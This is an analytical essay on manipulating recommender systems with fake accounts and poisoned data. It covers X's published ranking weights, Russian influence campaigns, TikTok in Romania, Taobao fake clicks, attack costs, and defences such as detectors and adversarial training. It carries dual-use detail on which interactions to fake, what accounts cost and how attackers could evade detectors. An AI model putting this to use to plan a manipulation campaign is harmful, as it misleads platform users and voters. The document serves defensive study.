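The release of 13 August added the working weights in the formula and the code that filters posts, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Outside researchers had already trained and run the Phoenix scorer, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company said this was to stop bad actors from getting around the rules or creating spam, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

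| Did outsiders get... | March 2023 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code? | Much of it | Yes, as a working pipeline | Yes, in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger |
| Weights in the formula? | Yes | The formula without the values | Yes |
| Trained models? | No | A small version of Phoenix | The configuration, and code to train a copy |
| Other users' interactions? | No | Not among the listed contents | Not among the reported contents |
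| Tools that detect rule-breaking? | Few | Some classifiers for spam and rule-breaking | Filters, but not the Grok systems |

After August 2026, an attacker on X therefore had grey-box access to the settings but not the interactions, whereas the grey-box attacker in the simulation by Fang and colleagues had every user's ratings and lacked one setting. Narayanan thinks data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If he is right, the interaction data X withheld are more valuable than the settings it disclosed.

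The small Phoenix model may be more useful to an attacker than the code. Anyone can calculate gradients on it to find out how a change to a user's history would alter the predictions for that user. This is the direct effect of fake data and would be relevant to profile pollution. To work out the training effect, the attacker would still need other people's interactions. The model has only two transformer layers and vectors of 256 numbers, so a calculation that works on it may not transfer to the system that X runs.

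Published settings also go out of date. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the weights in the August version as 20 for a predicted share by copying the link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Raising a viewer's predicted chance of copying the link by 0.1 percentage points would add as much to the score as raising the chance of a like by four points. By early December, the weight of a like was 0.708, and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, with three other values in between. These later figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, and are less certain than the company's own notes.

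Mick also found that X had begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the relevant label. He could not confirm that the rule was active because one switch was missing from the public code. If it was active, an attacker whose campaign relied on the published value of replies would have lost most of the benefit.

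### Whether publication helped manipulators

The clearest record of an attack around the time of the first release is *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. According to the entry, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many other accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and people exploited this "in the wild in March and April 2023". Twitter disputed that this was a vulnerability and described the effect of negative reactions on ranking as a design decision.

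The exploitation is hard to blame on the publication of the code, because Twitter released it on 31 March and any earlier exploitation did not depend on it. Users also do not need to know the code to organise a group to block somebody, since they can guess that blocks harm an account. Publication did help outsiders document the problem, and the entry links to a discussion in the code's public repository. Publication could also have shown attackers which negative signals to combine. The entry does not record how many accounts took part or how much reach their targets lost.

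The weight of −369 for reports applies to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports the post has received. If a viewer's predicted chance of reporting is 0.01%, the penalty is about 0.037, which cancels a 7.4% chance of a like. A group that files false reports to suppress a post therefore has to make the model expect reports from other people before this penalty affects what those people see. Lowering the reputation score described in the NVD entry was another way to suppress posts.

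Soon after the release, Narayanan judged it too early to tell whether the code would make the system easier to game. Two other changes at Twitter would have complicated any later comparison. The company had dismissed many engineers, which might have weakened its defences, so a rise in manipulation after March 2023 could have had other causes. It had also nearly closed the data access that outside researchers used to observe the platform, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. The public record contains accusations and examples from this period but no before-and-after count of manipulation.

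### Inflated views on X

A Russian campaign that began on X about a month after the August 2026 release is another place to look for signs that manipulators used published settings. Researchers attribute it to a network called Matryoshka, or Operation Overload. In mid-September, the research group Antibot4Navalny gave details of 16 videos to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, which described them in *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The videos carried CNN's logo and used fake celebrities to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats.

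Bloomberg reported on 16 October that the operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts, in an article that Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes. Bloomberg's journalists analysed 130 videos and fake newspaper pages from the previous month. Antibot4Navalny had identified many of these items, and two American organisations, Graphika and dTeam, confirmed and added to the findings, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*.

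The posts' view counts rose to as many as 200,000 within an hour, then abruptly stopped rising. One video had 50,839 views after 20 minutes, or about 42 a second, but only one repost. Another had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Most of the accounts had few followers and had been inactive for years. This is good evidence that somebody faked the views, although outsiders can't identify the individual viewers.

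The view counts are much weaker evidence that X recommended the videos to real people. If the fake views had led X to show a video widely, its view count should have kept growing after the bots stopped, unless X removed the post first. Most of the posts gained little traction, according to Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings. The operators may just have wanted the posts to look popular to anyone who came across them, which a high view count can do even if the recommender doesn't promote the video.

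The choice to fake views also suggests that the operators did not use the August release, or did not care about it. The published formula includes the predicted chance that a viewer will watch a video, but not the number of views the video already has. That number might matter elsewhere, for example when X decides which posts to consider, but an operator who had studied the weights would probably have faked some shares or replies as well. The network had been just as crude on TikTok, where some of its videos had ten times more likes than views, according to Odessa Journal, which cited researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

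Faking only views was cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 views on X, slightly more than the video with two likes received. At that price, 200,000 views for each of the 130 items in Bloomberg's sample would cost less than €1,700. The operators may run their own bots, so this estimates what a customer would pay for the same result. The operators also needed a supply of accounts. Antibot4Navalny's analysts told The Insider that in an earlier campaign, Matryoshka took new accounts from a list every day and kept the languages of their original owners. X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg connected to the midterm campaign, but new ones replaced them.

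Another Russian operation, which researchers call Storm-1516, relied more on people with an audience. In October 2026, a new account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Senate candidate, and 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three large accounts posted one of the videos, and other accounts shared it in replies to politicians and journalists. One of the videos received about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the company Alethea, reported in KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

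That total includes views by the large accounts' followers and may also include views added by the recommender or by bots. The followers could have seen the video even if nobody's recommendations changed. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told KPBS that such influencers know their audience and how to give it a message it wants to hear. Knowledge of an audience remains useful when a platform changes its model.

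### TikTok and Romania's election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known case in which officials suspected that manipulation had changed what a recommender showed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence reports about his campaign on TikTok. They described some 25,000 accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

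The 25,000 accounts supplied coordinated comments and other engagement. The paid videos were a different kind of signal because real people with real followers made them, even if viewers did not know the creators had been paid. Many voters also watched and shared Georgescu's videos because they liked them. TikTok's recommender would respond to all of this at once. Georgescu's reach on TikTok clearly grew, but the declassified reports do not show how much of that growth came from the accounts' fake interactions.

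On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It set out to examine whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections from its recommender, including coordinated or automated manipulation, and from its handling of political advertising. The Commission opens such proceedings when it suspects a breach, before it has established one. It can demand internal data, which matters because only TikTok has the logs that could be used to work out which recommendations would have been different without the suspicious accounts.

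The operators could have done everything described in the Romanian reports without knowing TikTok's model. Anyone who works in marketing knows that comments and popular creators can help a video spread. Operators can also bypass the recommender. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes one of Matryoshka's usual methods, in which one bot posts a fake clip and another links to it in comments on posts by major news outlets. The links reach the outlets' readers even if no recommender selects the clip.

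### Borrowed popularity on Taobao

Commercial manipulation gets less publicity than political campaigns, but its methods are often closer to the injection attacks in the research literature. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, recommendations account for most of the revenue and most of the traffic, and can connect a billion users to two billion items, according to *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024). Each product's page recommends similar or relevant products, so a seller whose product few people look for benefits from having it appear on a bestseller's page.

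In *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (2021), researchers from Alibaba, which owns Taobao, and several universities described how sellers try to get such places. Accounts click both a popular item and a weak one, so that the recommender treats the two as related. The paper calls this the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack. It is a commercial version of the fake co-visits that Yang, Gong and Cai tested on YouTube.

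Whether fake clicks can link a weak item to a bestseller depends on how the recommender adjusts for popularity. Suppose the bestseller has a million clicks and the weak item has 200, of which 150 come from fake accounts that also clicked the bestseller. If the recommender uses the share of the weak item's visitors who also visited the bestseller, the result is at least 75%, and it may treat the connection as strong. If it uses the share of the bestseller's visitors who also visited the weak item, the result is about 0.015%, and it ignores the connection. Knowing which share the recommender uses would help an attacker a lot, but a seller can also find out by trying the attack on one item and checking the page.

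The paper's detector looks for groups of accounts that have all clicked the same groups of items. This evidence has a different weakness from the evidence on X and TikTok. Alibaba's researchers used Taobao's own click logs, which show patterns that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders cannot easily check their conclusions. Finding a group of fake clicks also does not establish how many customers saw the weak item as a result. The sellers' use of this method suggests that they understood the basic principle of item-to-item recommendation, but not that they had the model's parameters.

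### Which campaigns leave a record

All these records are biased because they include only campaigns that somebody detected. Bloomberg's sources recognised the fake views on X by the sudden plateaus and the lack of likes. An operator who spread the views over a day and added a plausible number of likes would have been much harder to find. Taobao's detector finds groups of accounts with similar clicks, so it is most likely to miss attackers who vary the clicks between accounts.

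Knowledge of the model could make this bias worse, because an attacker who needs fewer accounts leaves fewer traces. The lack of known cases where manipulators used gradients is therefore weak evidence that nobody does. The known cases do show that many people attempt manipulation with no sign that they have knowledge of the model.

The choice of cases is also uneven, because journalists and research groups look hard for foreign interference before elections and have less reason to investigate why a phone case appears on a bestselling product's page. According to UA.News, X announced in October 2026 that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts over suspected influence operations by Iran, Russia and China. Such counts do not correct this imbalance, because an account can break the rules without changing anyone's recommendations.

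### What a million accounts would cost

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a new account past a platform's text-message verification. Over the year to July 2025, the average price across platforms was about $0.08 with a Russian phone number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. These prices make it possible to estimate the cost of an attack size of 1%.

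| Accounts | Russian numbers | American numbers | Japanese numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (MovieLens 100K) | $0.72 | $2.34 | $44 |
| 131 (Gowalla) | $10 | $34 | $646 |
| 1,000,000 (platform with 100 million users) | $80,000 | $260,000 | $4.9 million |

A million accounts would therefore cost less than many advertising campaigns if verification were the only expense. But the attacker also has to give the accounts believable histories and spread them across enough internet addresses. In the experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks. At that rate, an attacker would have to start with about 5.6 million accounts to have a million left after five weeks, and verifying them with American phone numbers would cost over $1.4 million. A seller might also be unable to supply that many numbers at the usual price.

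Buying engagement is cheaper than buying accounts because the provider reuses its accounts for other customers. In the same experiment, engagement cost about a quarter of a cent per interaction. But someone who orders 1,000 likes for one post and 1,000 for another can't be sure that the same accounts will deliver both. Bulk engagement can make a post look popular, but it is therefore less suitable for connecting a promoted item to its filler items.

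Few manipulators need to influence a whole platform. A seller of blues records wants to reach people who buy them, and in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 100 accounts were enough to take 43% of the recommended places within that category. Verifying those accounts with American phone numbers would cost $26. Promoting new or obscure items also takes few accounts. Verifying the 51 accounts that had a large effect on the sparse Amazon data in the study by Fang and colleagues would cost about $13.

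A region can also be a local target. The 25,000 accounts in the Romanian reports would be about 0.3% of the country's roughly nine million TikTok users, but 0.0025% of a billion users worldwide. Verifying them at around $0.10 each would cost about $2,500. The alleged payments to people who promoted Georgescu were about 150 times that amount, which suggests the operators valued real audiences far more than fake accounts.

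These prices also give a rough value for knowing the model. In the Amazon data, using the gradient saved about 21 of 72 accounts, worth less than $6 with American numbers. If the same ratio held for an attack with a million optimised accounts, which nobody has tested, the saving would be about $107,000. For a local target, the working time needed to calculate the gradient would probably cost more than the accounts it saves, unless the platform detects fake accounts so well that the attacker can keep only a few active.

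## Tests of defences, and which attacker to assume

The number of fake accounts an attacker can keep active depends on the platform's defences. The survey by Wang and colleagues divides these into filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, and robust training, which limits the harm done by whatever remains. An operator can also make the recommender harder to learn from by showing outsiders less or reacting to them more slowly. A defence that stops attackers who don't know about it may fail against one who has studied it, so test results depend heavily on what researchers assume the attacker knows.

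### Detectors that use ratings

Fang and colleagues tested a detector that uses only ratings and summarises each account in five numbers. Four measure how far the account's ratings are from each item's average. The fifth compares the items the account rated highest with its other items, because a fake account often gives the promoted item the top rating and its filler items ordinary ones. The detector then finds the most similar accounts in a labelled set of 150 real and 150 fake accounts, and classifies the account as real or fake according to the majority of those matches.

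The researchers produced the labelled fakes with the same attack that the detector had to catch, so the operator knew the attack. The attacker knew the recommender but did nothing to avoid the detector.

Even so, Fang and colleagues report that the detector missed 20% to 50% of the fakes, though their full results range from none, for small, simple attacks on MovieLens, to 55%, for a large attack on the Amazon data. Larger attacks were usually harder to detect, perhaps because a larger group of fakes is more varied.

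The detector also flagged 4% to 5% of real users on MovieLens and about 7% on the Amazon data. Real users vastly outnumber fakes, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. In the Amazon data, with an attack size of 1%, the detector flags about 40 of the 51 optimised accounts and about 370 real people, so nine out of ten flagged accounts are genuine. Fang and colleagues suggest showing flagged users popular items instead of personal recommendations. At the Amazon rate, that would affect about 7 million real people on a platform with 100 million users.

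Removing the flagged accounts reduced the optimised attack's HR@10 from 0.0625 to 0.0197 in this case. The 11 or so undetected fakes still got the promoted item recommended to about 93 of the remaining real users. The detector had no consistent effect on how much using the gradient helped the attack. At an attack size of 1%, the optimised attack's lead over the average attack grew from 57% to 101%, but at 0.5% it shrank from 75% to 10%.

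An attacker who knows about a detector can design accounts to pass it. The imitating accounts of Li and colleagues passed the t-test mentioned earlier because the researchers repeated the test with different balances between attack strength and imitation, then chose one at which it no longer found a difference. This attacker knew both the recommender and the test. The test was very simple, though, and accounts that pass it could fail another.

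### Detectors based on language models

Detectors that use only ratings ignore what the items are. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses titles and descriptions, because an attacker who chooses a fake account's items by formula may produce a mixture that no real person would choose.

Their system first uses a filter that takes little compute to pick out accounts whose histories closely resemble another account's or contain an unusual share of unpopular items. A language model then uses the descriptions of the items in each of these histories to classify the user as real or fake. The researchers tried this with Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, without training it further. They also trained a model about 50 times smaller on real users and on fake accounts from six attacks, with a larger penalty for missing a fake than for flagging a real user. They call the trained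 version SemanticShield.

Each cell in the table gives the share of fake accounts caught, then the share of real users flagged, both averaged over the six attacks. PCA-VarSelect, from 2009, analyses how accounts' ratings vary together. CBS starts with a few known fakes and spreads suspicion from them to connected accounts.

| Detector | MovieLens 1M | MIND (news) | Amazon clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
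| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield also caught 97% to 100% of the fakes from two attacks that were missing from its training data. But each test probably involved only about 60 fakes, because the detection rates for individual attacks are all multiples of one sixtieth. One more miss would therefore have lowered a result by 1.7 points. At SemanticShield's false-alarm rates, a platform with 100 million users would wrongly flag between 70,000 and 510,000 people.

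A more serious limitation is that all eight attacks predate the detector, so their inventors could not have tried to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could choose filler items that look like one person's taste, and vary them between accounts. Both language models are free to download, which would help the attacker check the accounts in advance. The recommender's gradients would not help with this. Using only plausible combinations of items might weaken the attack, but the results don't show by how much.

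*Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) compares several defences and includes a less favourable test of a language-model detector, LLM4Dec, which was trained only on accounts made by a random attack. On news data, it cut the hit ratio of a bandwagon attack by 51% when the target was matrix factorisation, and by 30% when it was LightGCN, a graph neural network. Hit ratios and detection rates aren't directly comparable, but a detector that caught nearly all the fakes would presumably have cut the hit ratio further.

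### Robust training

Robust training accepts that some fakes will stay in the data. In adversarial training, the operator repeatedly looks for the small change Δ to the user and item vectors that would raise the training loss most. The operator then trains the parameters θ to keep the loss low both with and without that change:

minimise L_train(θ) + λ L_train(θ + Δ)

where λ now sets how much the altered version counts. The hope is that a model trained to tolerate such changes will also move less when fake accounts push on it.

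This exercise only loosely resembles a real attack. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers do not alter vectors directly, and describe a variant in which the operator adds its own fake users during training. According to *LoRec* (2024), a paper on defending sequential recommenders, adversarial training also assumes attackers want to make recommendations worse in general, so it is weaker against attackers with other aims.

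*Improving the Shortest Plank* introduces a version called VAT. Its researchers found that fakes are most likely to influence users whose behaviour the model already fits well, so VAT makes larger changes to those users' vectors. The table compares VAT with four other defences for matrix factorisation on Gowalla data from 29,858 users. The attack columns give the percentage of users whose top 50 contained a promoted item, at an attack size of 1%. The attackers did not know the target's structure or parameters. The last column gives accuracy without an attack, measured as HR@20 (%) on places that users really visited.

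| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 11.4 |
| Denoising | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.292 | 0.355 | 10.5 |
| Detection during training (GraphRfi) | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial training (APR) | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial training (SharpCF) | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 | 13.2 |
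| Adversarial training (VAT) | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 13.4 |

VAT does best in every column. It cuts the reach of the attack by Huang and colleagues from about 60 users to 8, and the reach of the attack by Tang and colleagues from about 73 to 31. The other defences often increased the attacker's success, but results varied a lot between runs, so some of these increases may be due to chance.

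Denoising, which discards interactions that fit the user's and item's vectors poorly, failed more clearly on Yelp data with LightGCN. It cut the random attack's hit ratio from 0.38% to 0.06%, but raised that of Tang and colleagues' attack from 1.8% to 6.0%. Optimised fake interactions probably fit the vectors well, in which case denoising would have removed genuine interactions and kept fake ones.

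VAT also raised accuracy, by 18% on Gowalla, 9% on Yelp and 5% on the news data, whereas denoising and GraphRfi reduced it by about 8% on Gowalla. The gains are surprising, because Cheng and colleagues describe adversarial training as a compromise between accuracy and robustness that may not achieve the best of either. VAT's developers attribute part of the gain to less overfitting, which means the model learns fewer accidental details of each user's history. An operator whose model doesn't overfit might therefore gain nothing or lose accuracy. VAT's developers also ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test might be less favourable.

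The VAT paper reports a test against an attacker who takes the defence into account, which is rare. The researchers adapted the attack by Huang and colleagues and reran it on Gowalla. Its hit ratio against VAT rose from 0.028% to 0.033%, or from about eight users to ten. Against the best of the other defences, it rose from 0.034% to 0.049%. The attack had achieved 0.201% without a defence, so the informed attacker regained very little. The paper describes VAT as performing better against the adapted attack, but only its lead over the other defences improved. The researchers could not adapt the attack by Tang and colleagues, which had been more successful against VAT, so the evidence covers only one attack on one dataset. Jia and colleagues have a proof for their voting method that covers fully informed attackers, but only for small numbers of fakes.

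### Giving outsiders less to learn from

Other measures target attackers who depend on the recommender's outputs. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) introduces GRO, which makes a recommender harder to copy from its recommendation lists. The operator simulates the attacker by training a "student" model on the target's lists, then trains the target to keep its own loss low while making the student's loss high. A small change in a score usually leaves the order of a list unchanged and so gives no gradient. GRO solves this by representing each list as a table of swaps between items.

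GRO's developers report good results on three datasets. But GRO does not protect against an attacker who already has the model, or who has enough data to train a good surrogate, because that attacker does not need to copy it. *LLM4MEA* (2025), a paper on model extraction, describes research on both these attacks and defences against them as insufficient.

The effect of simpler defences can be estimated roughly from what known attacks require. For example, an operator can randomly vary its recommendation lists. The number of observations an attacker needs to detect an effect grows with the square of the variation's typical size, so doubling that size quadruples the number. The added variation would also make recommendations worse for users.

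Query limits do little where an attacker can easily create many accounts. The offline version of *Reverse Attack* used 100,000 lists, which 100 accounts could collect in ten days if the operator limited each account to 100 lists a day. CopyAttack needed only 500 lists for a full pass.

Delayed retraining is a bigger obstacle for attackers who learn by trial and error, but an attacker who computes the fake accounts on a surrogate model has to wait for only one retraining. Noise, query limits and slow retraining therefore do little against an attacker who already has the data and good gradients.

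A delay can work against every attacker if the operator uses it to check accounts. In the NATO centre's experiment, X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks. If X waited five weeks before training on new interactions, then discarded those from removed accounts, fewer than a fifth of the fakes would have any influence through training. On TikTok, which removed 4%, the wait would achieve almost nothing. The operator could still use new interactions immediately for the user's own recommendations and delay only their effect on other users' recommendations.

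Giving less weight to new accounts also works whatever the attacker knows, because it reduces the gradient itself. Take the earlier example in which eight real users gave item T two stars and one fake account gave it r stars. Each extra fake star raised the prediction by 0.1. If the fake account's rating counts for only a tenth as much, training gives

q(T) = (16 + 0.1r) ÷ 9.1

and each extra star adds about 0.011. An attacker needs ten such accounts to match one with full weight. Honest newcomers lose influence too, and an account's age is a poor guide to honesty. Most of the accounts that inflated views for the Matryoshka network on X had been inactive for years. An operator would do better to base the weight on an account's record of useful ratings, as Resnick and Sami proposed.

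### Which attacker to assume

Li and colleagues base their fully informed attacker on Kerckhoffs's principle, and warn that operators who assume a less informed one may badly underestimate the threat. The case for this view is strong. An operator can't know what former employees have told others, and can't replace a leaked algorithm as easily as a stolen password. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less. Secrecy can also make a defence look better than it is, as when a detector is tested only against attacks that predate it.

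Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows how a system works, but it allows the defender one secret, the key. The attacker in Li and colleagues' model has the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings, so the defender has no secret left. The principle is a good reason to assume that attackers know the algorithm, but a weaker reason to assume that they have the private viewing histories of a video service's users. An operator could also create something like a key, for example by choosing at random which accounts to inspect before each retraining.

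Tang and colleagues object that the results of white-box attacks may not carry over to realistic cases, where the target differs from the attacker's own model. Since the goal is defence, they want researchers to study attacks in practical settings and learn their limits. This objection is strongest when a white-box test would lead an operator to protect the wrong thing. An operator might closely guard its trained parameters even though attackers can train surrogates, or it might tune a detector to accounts that no outsider would produce. Such mistakes are plausible, because the accounts that Fang and colleagues optimised for a graph-based recommender lost most of their advantage on a different algorithm.

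The two sides disagree less about the attacker's access to data. Tang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has some or all of the training data, and call this reasonable for a worst case because Amazon reviews, Twitter follower lists and Quora upvotes are public.

The evidence on costs supports a third view, that the number and credibility of accounts matter more than access to the model. In the Amazon data, raising the attack size from 0.5% to 5% multiplied the optimised attack's hit ratio by nine. At an attack size of 1%, using the gradient gave a hit ratio only 1.6 times that of the average attack, and saved accounts worth less than $6. Resnick and Sami's limit on damage also depends on the number of accounts, and the known campaigns, whether they succeeded or failed, show no sign that the attackers had access to gradients.

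This view depends on accounts being cheap. If an operator makes credible accounts scarce, an attacker has more reason to work out the best use of each one, and knowledge of the model could become more useful. Fang and colleagues' detector had mixed results, which neither confirm this nor rule it out.

The third view is the most useful for deciding where to spend money, because checking and weighting accounts helps against attackers with any level of knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle is the better guide for testing a defence, because attackers can learn a lot about a detector by losing a few cheap accounts to it. A test in which they know nothing about the detector therefore gives little evidence of how long it will keep working.

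### What transparency rules give away

Laws that require platforms to explain their recommenders raise the same question in practice. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms other than small businesses to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These include the most significant criteria for what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change these criteria.

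"Parameters" here means criteria such as watch time or location, not the numbers that training produces. Article 27 does not require a platform to publish its code, exact weights, trained model, interaction data or detection rules.

An attacker could use such a statement to decide which kind of interaction to fake. X publishes its weights, which goes much further than Article 27 requires, and in August 2026 a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a like. Knowing that replies matter more than likes would save an attacker some trial and error, but it would not reveal how the model responds to fake data or make accounts any cheaper. A defence that depended on hiding this ranking would be weak, since attackers can discover much of it by experiment.

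The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users requires similar information about rankings. It exempts from disclosure algorithms and anything that would, with reasonable certainty, enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

Another part of the Digital Services Act, Article 40, could be more useful to a manipulator because it gives regulators and approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms. A leak of interaction data would help a manipulator much more than a list of criteria, even if it covered only some of the ratings, as the tests by Huang and colleagues suggest. The law therefore requires researchers to show that they can keep the data secure, and lets platforms ask for changes to a request that would create significant vulnerabilities.

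Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they have suspended an account or demoted a post for breaking the rules. An attacker would notice a suspension anyway, but a demotion notice reveals that the platform has caught an account that still appears to work. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which may not include political campaigns.
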